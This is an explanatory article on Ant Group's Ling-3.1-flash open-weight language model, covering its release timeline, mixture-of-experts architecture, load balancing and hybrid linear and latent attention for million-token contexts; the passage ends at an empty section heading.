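# Ling-3.1-flash: Ant Group's 560-billion-parameter open-weight model

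## What did Ant Group release, and when?

Ling-3.1-flash is a large language model from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. Ant launched it on 30 September 2026, at first only as a hosted service. On 15 October, Ant published the model's weights, the roughly 560 billion numbers, learned in training, that determine its output. Anyone with a large enough server can now download them and run the model without going through Ant. Ant launched a successor, Ling-3.2-flash, on 5 November and published that model's weights on 7 December.

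### What a developer gets

The files are on Hugging Face, a public repository of AI models, under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. Ant describes them there in a model card, inclusionAI's *Ling-3.1-flash*. The card links to ModelScope, a similar Chinese repository, and to OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to models hosted by other companies.

The model card has instructions for running the model with either SGLang, which Ant recommends, or vLLM. Both programs load the weights onto GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, and then answer requests over a network. A company can connect its own software to the server much as it would to a commercial AI service, but can keep its documents on its own machines. The server needs a lot of memory. Few laptops have more than 50 gigabytes, but according to TechNode's *Ant Group open-sources 560-billion-parameter Ling-3.1-flash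 AI model* (2026), the weights take up about 534 gigabytes before a compression step that Ant also developed.

Ant said it wanted teams to check the model's abilities and efficiency on their own tasks and hardware, according to *蚂蚁百灵正式开源Ling-3.1-flash* (2026), a notice on the Chinese business site 财经网. 杨 (2026), in *蚂蚁百灵正式开源Ling-3.1-flash* on the Chinese technology site DoNews, adds that Ant had presented the model in September as a tool for office work, medical communication and software development, and now hoped other teams would build those uses into their own business. 杨 also says it can help make marketing pages, mobile app screens, editable vector graphics and small browser games, among other things. TechNode mentions coding, long professional documents and work as an agent, meaning a model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a terminal. inclusionAI's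 model card adds finance and materials science. These uses are the vendor's own account of its product.

### Tokens, parameters and the context window

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are often part of a word. Software splits the input into tokens, and the model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, with higher scores for tokens that are more likely to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation. A page of output takes hundreds of these rounds. Engineers call this use of a finished model inference, to distinguish it from training. The vocabulary of Ling-3.2-flash has 157,184 entries, according to a Japanese guide to downloadable models, Local Model Watch's *「Ling-3.2-flash」1Mコンテキスト対応のマルチモーダルMoEモデル* (2026).

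Parameters are the learned numbers in that calculation. During training, software adjusts them a little at a time over an enormous quantity of text to improve the model's predictions. Ant trained its earlier Ling-2.6 base models on about 9.6 trillion tokens, according to Hugging Face's *Ling-2.6-flash-base*, in addition to the training of the Ling-2.0 models it converted them from. After training the parameters stay fixed, so a copy of them is, for practical purposes, a copy of the model. Parameters are also called weights, usually when people mean the files. Open weights are weights that anyone may download and run, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Much of the press coverage calls the October release "open source", a looser term.

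Ant gives two sizes for each of these models: total parameters and active parameters, which are the ones used to process any one token. Ling-3.1-flash has about 560 billion parameters in total, of which about 25 billion are active. The total largely determines how much memory the model needs, while the active count largely determines how much computation each token takes, and so strongly affects speed and price.

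Ant says Ling-3.1-flash has a context window of one million tokens. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including the user's question, any attached documents, and the answer as the model writes it. A token is commonly estimated at three-quarters of an English word, so one million tokens is around 750,000 words, or several long novels.

Ant also calls Ling-3.1-flash a hybrid reasoning model, meaning that it can either answer directly or first write out intermediate steps, sometimes thousands of tokens long. Writing out the steps tends to help with hard problems but adds time and expense on easy ones.

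### Ant Group, inclusionAI and the Ling family

Ant Group operates Alipay, one of China's two dominant mobile payment services, and is an affiliate of the e-commerce company Alibaba. Its language models come from a team called Bailing (百灵, "lark") in Chinese and Ling in English. Ant publishes the models through its research group inclusionAI. News reports therefore credit the same model to Ant Group, Ant Bailing, Ant Ling or inclusionAI.

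Ling is one of several model lines on Ant Group's Hugging Face page, which sorts the group's models into some twenty collections. Others include Ring, for reasoning models, and Ming, for models that handle images and sound as well as text. For some time, Ling models did not reason at length, and inclusionAI describes *Ling-2.5* as the "newest flagship non-reasoning model series". Ant defended that choice in the release text for the next version, *Ling-2.6-flash* on Hugging Face. It argued that agents already consume large numbers of tokens and questioned whether frequent, everyday agent tasks also need long reasoning.

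Ant combined both modes in one model with Ling-3.0-flash, the direct predecessor of Ling-3.1-flash. According to Ant's model card on Hugging Face, Ling-3.0-flash matches or beats the company's previous flagship, Ring-2.6-1T, on key benchmarks with about 12.4% of the flagship's total parameters and 8.1% of its active ones. Those percentages imply that Ring-2.6-1T has about a trillion parameters, of which some 63 billion are active.

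### From August to October

Ant open-sourced Ling-3.0-flash on 7 August 2026, according to DoNews' *蚂蚁集团开源百灵新模型Ling-3.0-flash* (2026). This short item carries a notice that an AI model wrote it, so it is weaker evidence than the reporting on the later releases. Its parameter counts, 124 billion total and 5.1 billion active, match Ant's own model card.

Less than two months later, on 30 September, Ant launched Ling-3.1-flash as a hosted service, with free access for two weeks. During that trial, Ant capped requests at 256,000 tokens, so users could not try the full million-token window, according to TechNode's *Ant Group launches Ling-3.1-flash with 560 billion parameters* (2026).

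Accounts from that week differ on when the weights were due. TechNode wrote that inclusionAI planned to enable the full window and release the model after the trial. Dobler (2026), in *Ling-3.1-flash*, published on 2 October in the German web magazine Dr. Web, wrote that open weights would follow only after paid access began. A two-week trial starting on 30 September would have ended on 14 October, and Ant published the weights the next day. Both writers were most likely describing the same plan, in which Ant would start charging as soon as the trial ended, but TechNode gives no date for the first paid day. Any period of paid access before the weights were released lasted only about a day, so the difference mattered little to developers.

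The release date is well established. 财经网 and 杨 both reported the release on 15 October, and the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 confirmed it the next morning in *蚂蚁百灵开源Ling-3.1-flash* (2026).

### Did Ling-3.2-flash replace it?

Three weeks after the weights came out, Ant launched Ling-3.2-flash. It has the same 560 billion total and 25 billion active parameters and the same million-token window, but it accepts images and video as well as text. Ant says it concentrated on complex visual understanding, agent tasks with many steps, work with three-dimensional objects, and medical uses that combine text and images. As in September, Ant offered a hosted service that was free for the first two weeks. TechNode's *Ant launches Ling-3.2-flash multimodal model with million-token context* (2026) dates the launch to 5 November, citing Ant's developer change log. *百灵大模型 Ling 3.2 Flash 发布* (杨, 2026), published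 early the next morning, has Ant announcing the model "today", 6 November. TechNode's date is the better one because it comes from Ant's own log.

Ant released the weights for Ling-3.1-flash 15 days after the model's launch. The Ling-3.2-flash weights took 32 days, according to Local Model Watch, which says the files appeared on Hugging Face on 7 December, Japanese time, again under the MIT licence. Until then, Ling-3.1-flash remained the general-purpose model of this size that developers could download, although the hosted service already offered Ling-3.2-flash.

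Ling-3.2-flash is now Ant's newest model of this size, and it leaves few reasons to start a new project on Ling-3.1-flash. Local Model Watch measures the newer model's files at 535 gigabytes, practically the same as Ling-3.1-flash's, so a team with a server for one can probably run the other. Ant's own tests also show gains on work that involves no pictures, such as multi-step engineering in existing code.

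Reports of the November launch of Ling-3.2-flash do not mention Ant withdrawing Ling-3.1-flash, and Ant could not recall the copies that people had already downloaded. Ant also released a medical model based on Ling-3.1-flash, described in inclusionAI's *LingSante-3.1-flash*. Toolome's *LingSante-3.1-flash*, an entry in a directory of AI tools for biology, dates the medical model to 22 November, more than two weeks after the launch of Ling-3.2-flash. This is only modest evidence of continuing support, because Ant may well have begun the medical training before the newer model was ready.

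The results that Local Model Watch takes from Ant's card for Ling-3.2-flash list the previous generation as "Ling-3.1-flash-1019". The suffix looks like a date, 19 October, four days after Ant released the weights on 15 October. If so, Ant had revised the model by then, and comparisons with Ling-3.2-flash that use these scores may not apply to the original weights.

### Why a model of this size has the name "flash"

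AI companies commonly use "flash" for a model that is smaller, faster and cheaper than their flagship. Ant followed this convention until September.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-2.6-flash | 104 billion | 7.4 billion | 7.1% |
| Ling-3.0-flash | 124 billion | 5.1 billion | 4.1% |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 560 billion | 25 billion | 4.5% |
| Ling-3.2-flash | 560 billion | 25 billion | 4.5% |

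These are Ant's rounded figures. Automatic counts of the parameters in the published files are slightly higher, at 572 billion for LingSante-3.1-flash and 108 billion for the base version of Ling-2.6-flash.

Ling-3.0-flash has somewhat more total parameters than Ling-2.6-flash but uses less computation per token, as a buyer might expect of a "flash" model. Ling-3.1-flash has four and a half times as many total parameters as Ling-3.0-flash and almost five times as many active parameters, though the version number rose by only 0.1. In the introduction to the model card, inclusionAI describes the model as an upgrade that "builds upon Ling-3.0-flash" but doesn't explain why it kept the "flash" name. One guess is that Ant may mean "flash" relative to its largest models, since Ling-3.1-flash still uses well under half as many parameters per token as Ring-2.6-1T.

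On 24 November, Ant returned to the smaller size under a different label, releasing Ling-3.2-air with 124 billion parameters in total and 5.5 billion active, as 凤凰网's *蚂蚁Ling-3.2-air模型发布并开源* (2026) reports. TechNode's *Ant releases Ling-3.2-air multimodal model under MIT license* (2026) reports that the weights came out the same day under the MIT licence. Ant compares this model with Ling-3.0-flash-VL, an image-and-video version of Ling-3.0-flash whose Hugging Face card lists the same total and active parameter counts. For a team that bought a server to fit Ling-3.0-flash, "air" is therefore the more suitable upgrade, because the current "flash" needs more than four times the memory at the same numerical precision.

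## How does a 560-billion-parameter model use only 25 billion per token?

Ling-3.1-flash is a mixture of experts (MoE), a design in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel subnetworks, called experts. Almost all of the model's parameters belong to experts, so each token uses only a small fraction of them. In a dense model, every token uses all of the parameters.

inclusionAI describes LingSante-3.1-flash, the medical model built on Ling-3.1-flash, as a mixture of experts. 凤凰网 likewise reports that Ling-3.1-flash has routed experts, meaning subnetworks that process only the tokens a router sends to them. The model's layer and expert counts are unconfirmed, so its predecessor has to serve as the example. Ling-3.0-flash has 42 layers, two of them dense. Each of the other 40 has 512 routed experts, of which eight work on any one token, and one shared expert, which works on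 every token.

### One token's path through a layer

Ling-3.0-flash represents each token as a list of 2,560 numbers, which each layer modifies in turn. A layer first runs attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. An MoE layer replaces the single large feed-forward network with a router and a pool of small feed-forward networks.

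The router stores 2,560 learned numbers for each expert. It multiplies them by the token's 2,560 numbers, pair by pair, and adds up the products. This gives each of the 512 experts a raw score, which a simple function converts to a value between 0 and 1. The software uses only the eight experts with the highest scores for this token and skips the other 504.

Each of the eight selected experts turns the token's list into a new list of the same length. The layer multiplies each output by a weight based on the router's score, adds up the results, and adds the output of the shared expert:

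y = S(x) + g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g₈E₈(x)

Here x is the token's list of numbers, S is the shared expert, E₁ to E₈ are the eight selected experts and g₁ to g₈ are their weights. In a common version of the design, each weight is the expert's score divided by the sum of the eight selected scores, so the weights add up to one. If a smaller model selected two experts, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, their weights would be 0.6 and 0.4. The model adds y to x and passes the result to the next layer, which has its own router and its own pool of experts. By the end, a token has used 320 of Ling-3.0-flash's 20,480 routed experts.

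The word "expert" is a little misleading, because nobody assigns one expert to medicine and another to Python. Any specialisation develops during training. The shared expert is meant to reduce duplication. Ericsson (2025) explains in *Ling 2.0 and MoE Scaling Laws* that it frees the routed experts from encoding overlapping features. Without it, many of the 512 routed experts might each need their own copy of the same basic material.

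### Load balancing

As an MoE trains, its router can send a growing share of tokens to a few experts, a problem dense models don't have. Early on, the router's scores are close to random, and by chance some experts get more tokens than others. An expert improves only through the tokens it processes, so these experts improve more, training raises their scores, and they get even more tokens. In the worst case, a handful of experts process nearly all the tokens, while the rest take up memory and contribute almost nothing.

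Imbalance also wastes hardware. Operators usually spread a large model's experts over several GPUs, and a layer finishes only when the slowest GPU does. If one GPU holds the most heavily used experts, the others wait for it. With a perfectly even load, each routed expert in Ling-3.0-flash would receive one token in 64, or 64 tokens from a batch of 4,096.

The traditional remedy is an auxiliary loss, an extra penalty during training. For each expert, the training software multiplies the fraction of tokens the expert received by its average router score, then adds up the results. The total is high when a few experts have both many tokens and high scores, so lowering it spreads tokens more evenly. But the penalty also competes with the main goal of predicting text. It has to be strong enough to correct the imbalance, but if it is too strong, tokens go to less suitable experts.

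Some newer models replace the penalty with an adjustable bonus for each expert. The bonus is added to the expert's score when the model picks the top eight, but not when it weights their outputs. After each training step, the software lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. For example, if an expert scores 0.50 and the cut-off is 0.52, a bonus of 0.03 gets it selected, but its weight still depends on the original 0.50.

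Ant used this "auxiliary-loss-free" approach in an earlier model, Ling-flash-2.0, according to the technical blog ThakiCloud. The method is still used elsewhere. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report on another Chinese model, describes a version for models that handle images as well as text. Ant may well have kept the approach for Ling-3.0-flash and Ling-3.1-flash, but this is unconfirmed.

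### Where the parameters are

An expert in Ling-3.0-flash consists of three grids of parameters. Two of them each convert the token's 2,560 numbers into 768. The expert combines the two results, and the third grid converts them back into 2,560 numbers. Each grid has 2,560 × 768 entries, so one expert has

3 × 2,560 × 768 = 5,898,240 parameters,

or about 5.9 million. The 512 routed experts in one layer have about 3.02 billion parameters between them, and 40 such layers have 120.8 billion. That is 97% of the model's 124 billion.

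The same arithmetic accounts for the active parameters, if the shared expert is the same size as a routed one.

| Part of Ling-3.0-flash | Parameters stored | Parameters used per token |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 120.8 billion | 1.9 billion |
| Shared experts | 0.2 billion | 0.2 billion |
| Feed-forward networks in the two dense layers | 0.1 billion | 0.1 billion |
| Everything else, mainly attention and vocabulary | 2.9 billion | 2.9 billion |
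| Total | 124 billion | 5.1 billion |

The "everything else" row is what remains after subtracting the other rows from Ant's rounded totals. It comes to 2.9 billion in both columns. Every token uses nearly all of these parameters, so the two figures should be close, and the match suggests that the breakdown is right.

Only eight of the 512 routed experts, about 1.6%, work on a given token, yet 4.1% of the whole model is active. Attention and the other always-active parts make up the difference. They account for more than half of the active parameters but only a tiny part of what the server has to store. The 4.5% active share of Ling-3.1-flash is therefore not enough to work out how many experts it has, because many combinations of expert count, expert size and attention design would produce that figure.

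*Ling-3.0-flash-MXFP4*, an independent compressed version of the model published on Hugging Face by olka-fi, supports the calculation by putting the routed experts at about 95% of the weights. The original files take up 255 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which implies 127.5 billion parameters, and 120.8 billion is about 95% of that. The total exceeds Ant's 124 billion because the files include an extra layer for predicting several tokens ahead. A layer of 512 experts would add about 3 billion parameters, close to the difference. A similar layer might explain why Hugging Face counts 572 billion parameters in LingSante-3.1-flash, not 560 billion.

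Ant's compression of Ling-3.1-flash allows a rough estimate of how much of the model consists of routed experts. Ant reduced the routed experts from 8 bits per parameter to about 4.25, counting the scaling factors that the smaller format needs, and kept the dense layers at 8 bits. According to 凤凰网, this cut the weights by 45%, from about 534 to 292 gigabytes. If the entire model were routed experts, the cut would have been 47%. The routed experts therefore make up roughly 97% of the weights, a share similar to that in Ling-3.0-flash.

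Ant thus kept the share of parameters that Ling-3.1-flash uses per token about the same as in its much smaller predecessor. Other recent models use similar shares. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* gives 18 billion active parameters out of 320 billion for GLM-5.3-Flash and 40 billion out of 744 billion for GLM-5.2. These shares, 5.6% and 5.4%, are slightly higher than that of Ling-3.1-flash.

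### Why the saving is in computation and not in memory

Each active parameter requires about two arithmetic operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. Ling-3.1-flash therefore needs roughly 50 billion operations per token, plus some work in the attention layers that depends on the length of the text. A dense model with 560 billion parameters would need about 1.1 trillion, or 22 times as many.

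The server still has to hold all 560 billion parameters, because the choice of experts depends on the token and changes from one layer to the next. Ling-3.0-flash picks eight of 512 routed experts for each token in each of 40 layers. If the load were even and the choices were independent from token to token, a 500-token page would use all but about eight of the 20,480 routed experts. Real text is more repetitive, so more of them would stay idle, but the operator would not know in advance which ones. Some programs keep idle experts in slower memory and fetch them when needed, which causes delays while the data moves.

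How much an operator gains also depends on traffic. To produce one token for one user, the GPUs read only the active parameters from memory. With several hundred users at once, they read nearly every expert, each for only a few tokens. A dense model also reads all its parameters at every step, but it applies each one to the whole batch. An MoE therefore needs many more simultaneous requests before its GPUs work at full efficiency, so a company running Ling-3.1-flash for a small team may see much less than a 22-fold saving over a dense model of the same size. According to Ant Ling, the company's developer site, a model that uses its parameters efficiently can still feel slow if the server keeps recomputing long histories.

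### Does a sparse model perform as well as a dense one?

The low cost per token would be a poor bargain if the extra parameters did little for quality. Ant's Ling team studied this before it built the Ling-2.0 series, from which the current models descend. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and measured what they call efficiency leverage:

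efficiency leverage = computation a dense model needs ÷ computation an MoE needs

Both models must reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A leverage of 2 means that the MoE reaches that loss with half the computation.

Such comparisons are easy to get wrong, because a setting that suits one design can hold back another. The team therefore first searched for good learning rates and batch sizes for each type of model. It found that, with the same total computation, the best MoE uses less computation per token than the best dense model and trains on more text. In the main experiments, it varied one design feature at a time and trained each model on more than three times the theoretically ideal number of tokens, to mimic commercial practice.

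The activation ratio, the share of experts (including shared ones) that process a given token, mattered most. For Ling-3.0-flash it is 9 out of 513, or about 1.75%. The team kept the number and size of the active experts fixed and enlarged the pool from 2 experts to 256. Computation per token stayed the same, but the loss kept falling as the activation ratio shrank, down to the lowest ratio tested, 0.8%. The advantage over dense models also grew with the training budget.

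Expert size had a less straightforward effect. When the team split the same capacity into more and smaller experts, going from 64 to 512 while keeping the computation per token constant, the loss fell at first and then rose. The team measures expert size by granularity, which is twice the length of the token's list divided by the internal width of an expert, and recommends a value between 8 and 12. For Ling-3.0-flash it is 2 × 2,560 ÷ 768, or 6.7, so the experts are somewhat larger than recommended. One reason could be uneven routing, which the study found worsens performance and makes larger experts preferable.

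In other respects, Ling-3.0-flash follows the study closely. Tian and colleagues found that a single shared expert was generally best in large training runs, and Ling-3.0-flash has one. They also found that making the first few layers dense barely changed efficiency but helped to even out the routing, and Ling-3.0-flash has two dense layers. Ant also moved towards sparser designs. According to ThakiCloud, Ling-flash-2.0 used one in 32 of its routed experts for each token, and Ling-3.0-flash uses one in 64.

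The team combined its results in one formula:

leverage = Â^(α + β log G + γ(log G)²)

G is the granularity, and β and γ are constants fitted to the experiments. Â is an adjusted activation ratio, roughly the actual ratio plus 1.6 percentage points. The exponent is negative, so a smaller Â gives higher leverage, and α makes the exponent more negative as the training budget grows. Because of the added 1.6 points, the benefit tapers off in very sparse models. Scaling the study's prediction of about 7 at a ratio of 3.1% with this formula gives only about 9 at Ling-3.0-flash's 1.75%, with the same granularity and budget.

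### The sevenfold saving

To test the prediction, the team trained two models on the same trillion tokens: Ling-mini-beta, an MoE with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. Their final losses were within about 0.01 of each other, and Ling-mini-beta averaged 45.5 on 34 benchmarks, against 44.0 for the dense model. Since the dense model used about seven times as many parameters per token, the team concluded that the MoE had a leverage of more than 7.

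This is good evidence that the two models were about equal, but weak evidence that the sparse one was better. According to the paper's introduction, Ling-mini-beta had the lower final loss, but according to the detailed account, it "nearly" matched the dense model. The benchmark average also hides large differences. Ling-mini-beta scored 35.7 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where the dense model scored 48.0. Its biggest lead was on the programming test HumanEval-Plus, where it scored 51.8 against 35.4. That result is odd, because Ling-mini-beta scored only 35.4 on the original HumanEval, which has the same problems with less demanding checks. The two tests probably used different prompts or settings.

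Ling-mini-beta also needs more memory than the dense model it matched, since it has almost three times as many parameters to store. Leverage doesn't measure this difference, because Tian and colleagues count only theoretical arithmetic operations. They acknowledge that hardware and software can make actual running times quite different, and that they may have missed interactions between features by changing only one at a time.

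Ling-3.1-flash is far outside the range of these experiments, with 20 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study. The team fitted its formula to training runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ operations. Training Ling-3.1-flash on one trillion tokens would take 1.5 × 10²³ operations, or 500 times as many, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. Ling-mini-beta also used a conventional form of attention and handled texts of up to 8,000 tokens, so the comparison provides little evidence about work with very long documents.

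A 2022 study by Clark and colleagues concluded that the advantage of MoE models shrinks beyond a certain size. Tian and colleagues attribute this to Clark's team training every model on the same dataset, which would leave the MoE models undertrained. That explanation is plausible and fits their own finding that MoE models need more text. They also cite a study by Zoph and colleagues from the same year, in which the gains from sparsity diminished significantly beyond 256 experts, half the number in each MoE layer of Ling-3.0-flash.

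If Ling-3.1-flash had a leverage of 7, it would perform as well with 25 billion active parameters as a dense model with about 175 billion. To check this directly, Ant would have to train such a dense model on the same data, using roughly seven times as much compute as it used for Ling-3.1-flash.

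## How can it read a million tokens?

A mixture of experts reduces the computation needed for each token, but it doesn't address the extra computation that long texts require. That comes from attention, the part of each layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. In ordinary "full" attention, each new token takes more work than the one before. Ling-3.0-flash avoids most of this increase by using full attention in only seven of its 42 layers. The other 35 keep a fixed-size memory of the text. Ling-3.1-flash very probably mixes the two kinds of layer as well, but the proportion is unconfirmed.

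### Why long texts are expensive

A full-attention layer computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. To process a token, the layer multiplies its query by the key of each earlier token, number by number, and adds up the products. This gives one score per earlier token. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the layer's output is the weighted average of the values:

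output = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

If a contract names the supplier on its first page, a layer working on the words "the supplier" 300 pages later can give most of the weight to that name.

Because every token must be compared with all the earlier ones, the computation grows with the square of the length. A text of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 pairs to score, while a text of a million tokens has about 500 billion. Each layer also repeats the calculation in several parallel "heads" (32 in Ling-3.0-flash), which have their own learned parameters.

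Reading long texts also takes a lot of memory. While the model writes an answer, the server stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache so that the model doesn't have to recompute them at each step. The cache grows with every token. If each of 32 heads has a key and a value of 128 numbers, one layer stores 8,192 numbers per token, or about 16 kilobytes at two bytes each. With 42 such layers, a single conversation of a million tokens would need 688 gigabytes, more than the weights of Ling-3.1-flash. A second conversation of the same length would need as much again. Many models shrink the cache by letting heads share keys and values, but it still grows with the text.

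### Linear attention

Linear attention leaves out the softmax. The weight of an earlier token is then simply its key multiplied by the current query, and this allows the layer to do the sums in a different order. It can combine each value with its key as the token arrives, add the result to a running total, and apply the query only at the end:

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ + vᵢ ⊗ kᵢ

output = Wᵢqᵢ

The symbol ⊗ means the layer multiplies every number in the value by every number in the key. Each list has 128 numbers, so the result is a 128 × 128 grid. The running total W therefore holds 16,384 numbers per head, whether the layer has read ten tokens or a million. The work per token also stays constant, so a text twice as long takes twice the work instead of four times.

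The drawback is that all tokens share one grid. Keys of 128 numbers can point in at most 128 fully independent directions. In a text of more than 128 tokens, some keys must overlap, so a query meant for one value also brings back traces of others. The simple version also never deletes anything. If a document gives a price and later corrects it, the layer adds the new price without removing the old one.

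### Kimi Delta Attention

Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) deals with both problems by fading old content and correcting stored values. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, introduced it in the 2025 paper *Kimi Linear*. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), a comparison of several such methods, sets out the update, which goes as follows for each token:

1. The layer computes a gate, a list of numbers between 0 and 1 with one entry for each position in the key. It multiplies each column of the grid by its entry, which fades some columns more than others.
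2. It multiplies the faded grid by the new key. The result is the value that the memory currently associates with that key.
3. It subtracts this from the token's actual value, which leaves the error.
4. It multiplies the error by a number β, which sets the strength of the correction, combines it with the key and adds it to the grid.
5. It multiplies the updated grid by the query to get the output.

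Written as one formula, with D for the grid that has the gate's entries on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the update is:

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁Dᵢ + βᵢ(vᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁Dᵢkᵢ) ⊗ kᵢ

For example, suppose keys have two numbers, values have one, and the memory's grid is [10, 4]. A new token has the key (1, 0), the value 3 and the gate (0.9, 0.5). Fading changes the grid to [9, 2]. The memory now returns 9 for this key, so the error is 3 − 9 = −6. If β is 1, the layer adds −6 to the first entry and gets [3, 2], so the new value replaces the old one. If β is 0.5, the first entry becomes 6, halfway between 9 and 3. Simple linear attention, which has no fading or correction, would have added 3 to the original 10 and stored 13.

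Gated DeltaNet, an earlier method, makes the same correction but fades the entire grid at a single rate. In the example, a rate of 0.9 would have left 3.6 in the second entry instead of 2. KDA's separate rate for each column lets a layer keep some kinds of information for a long time while it clears others quickly. *Linear Attention Architectures* notes that KDA's update becomes Gated DeltaNet's if all the entries in the gate are equal, and that β is still a single number, so KDA has finer control over what it forgets than over what it rewrites.

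### How KDA compares with full attention

Moonshot tested KDA by training three models with the same recipe but different attention. Each had 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The first used full attention in every layer, in the compressed form described below. The second, Kimi Linear, had three KDA layers for every full-attention layer, and the third used Gated DeltaNet in place of KDA.

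Kimi Linear scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with short inputs, against 47.2 for full attention. On RULER, which tests how well models find and track details planted in long texts, it scored 84.3 at 128,000 tokens, against 81.3. It needed up to 75% less KV cache, because three in four of its layers have none, and at a million tokens it produced text up to six times as fast. Much of that speedup came from the smaller cache, which leaves room to serve more requests at once.

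The hybrid was more efficient than full attention and also scored higher overall, which is surprising, though the matched training makes the result fairly convincing. Full attention still did better on two of the long-text tests, LongBench v2 and Frames. The quality tests also stopped far short of a million tokens, so the headline figure for that length measures only speed.

The results apply less directly to Ling-3.0-flash, in which only one layer in six uses full attention. When Moonshot's team varied the mix in trial models, three other layers for each full-attention layer gave the best predictions on new text. A ratio of seven to one did as well on the training text but worse on new text. Ant used a ratio of five to one in Ling-3.0-flash, which is between these two.

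### Why seven layers keep full attention

The fixed memory is very small for a long text. If Ling-3.0-flash's heads are 128 numbers wide, its KDA memory holds about 18 million numbers. For a million-token text, that is about 18 numbers per token, far too few to record each token exactly. This memory can still keep the general drift of a document, but it is likely to lose an account number that appears once on page 40. Vercel, a cloud company that sells access to Ling-3.0-flash, says the periodic full-attention layers preserve "exact token-to-token recall".

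Those layers use multi-head latent attention (MLA), which is full attention with a compressed cache. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in 2024. An MLA layer uses a learned grid of numbers to compress each token into one short list of numbers, and stores that list instead of separate keys and values for every head. Other learned grids can recover every head's keys and values from the list. In practice, software usually builds this step into the query and output calculations, so it can work on the compressed list directly.

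The usual size is 576 numbers, 64 of which record the token's position, or about a fourteenth of the 8,192 in the earlier example. The compression loses some detail, but every token still has its own entry, which a later query can retrieve however far back it is.

Hugging Face lists 35 KDA layers and seven MLA layers in Ling-3.0-flash, stacked five to one. A token passes through five layers that read the fixed memory, then one that can look up any earlier token, and the pattern occurs seven times. Ant trained the model with this layout from the start, whereas it made its earlier Ling-2.6 models by converting finished ones. According to inclusionAI, the flash version of Ling-2.6 has seven layers of Lightning Attention, an older kind of linear attention, for each MLA layer.

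The layout has a clear effect at moderate lengths. LMSYS (2026), the organisation behind SGLang, ran Ling-3.0-flash for one user on four Nvidia GPUs and found that MLA attention took only 244 microseconds per step with 8,000 tokens of context. But 8,000 tokens is under 1% of a million, and the work in the MLA layers increases as the text gets longer.

### How large is the cache at one million tokens?

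With 576 numbers of two bytes each, seven MLA layers store

7 × 576 × 2 = 8,064 bytes per token,

or about 8 gigabytes for a million tokens. The table compares this with two alternatives for a model of the same depth.

| Attention in a 42-layer model | Cache per token | Cache for one million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention, 32 heads with separate keys and values | 688 kilobytes | 688 gigabytes |
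| MLA in every layer | 48 kilobytes | 48 gigabytes |
| 7 MLA layers and 35 KDA layers | 8 kilobytes | 8 gigabytes |

The KDA memories would add less than 0.1 gigabytes to the last row, however long the text is. Compression reduces memory use by a factor of 14, and the hybrid layout reduces it by a further factor of six.

The evidence for the figure of 576 is good but indirect. *0007 ling3 config extension*, a settings file for a much smaller model of the same design, lists 512 and 64 for the two parts. The file's origin is unclear, so it would be weak evidence alone, but a measurement on the full-size model agrees with it. In vLLM's guide to Ling-3.0-flash, a server with 105.15 gibibytes of cache has room for 52.38 requests of 262,144 tokens, or 2.01 gibibytes per request. Seven layers with 576 numbers per token would need 1.97 gibibytes. The remaining 2% leaves room for the KDA memories.

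The number of MLA layers in Ling-3.1-flash is unknown. If Ant kept the same width, each layer would add about 1.15 gigabytes of memory per million tokens, so ten layers would need 11.5 gigabytes and 20 would need 23. Either amount is small compared with the weights, at least for a single user.

Even with a small cache, long texts take a lot of computation to process because MLA layers still compare each new token with all earlier ones. Based on the head sizes in the same settings file, the seven MLA layers of Ling-3.0-flash would need at least 140 billion operations for each new token at the end of a million-token text, compared with about 10 billion for the model's 5.1 billion active parameters. Attention would start to take more operations than the rest of the model at around 70,000 tokens, or at about 12,000 if all 42 layers used MLA.

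KDA also makes it harder to reuse work from earlier requests. Many requests begin with the same material, such as a long manual or the history of an agent's task. With full attention, a server can keep the cache from one request and reuse it up to the exact token where the next request differs. A KDA memory blends all the tokens so far, so the server can't recover an earlier state from it and must save copies at chosen points. According to SGLang's guide to Ling-3.0-flash, one consequence is that the server cannot move that model's cache to main memory when the GPUs fill up. Another is that, by default, it skips shared storage for a new request with more than 8,192 uncached tokens.

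### Does Ling-3.1-flash have the same layout?

Ling-3.1-flash is probably a hybrid. inclusionAI tags its files "bailing_hybrid", the same model type as olka-fi's compressed copy of Ling-3.0-flash, and says the new model builds on the old one. The tag does not show how many layers of each kind there are.

Ling-3.1-flash may not have a five-to-one ratio, because Ant has changed the ratio before. Ling-2.6-flash has a ratio of seven to one, and a small relative of Ling-3.0-flash has three to one. vLLM's *Ling-3.0-tiny* describes that model's 24 layers as repeated groups of three KDA layers and one MLA layer. The introduction to the Ling-3.1-flash model card mentions "improvements in architecture" but does not name any. Ant could have added MLA layers to improve recall over a longer window, or changed something unrelated to attention.

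Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows that the general design can work at this scale. According to SGLang's *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and supports a million tokens natively, with 69 KDA layers and 24 MLA layers, a ratio of nearly three to one. At the same width of 576, its cache would take about 28 gigabytes per million tokens, so Moonshot accepted a larger cache than a five-to-one ratio would have required.

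### Extending the window

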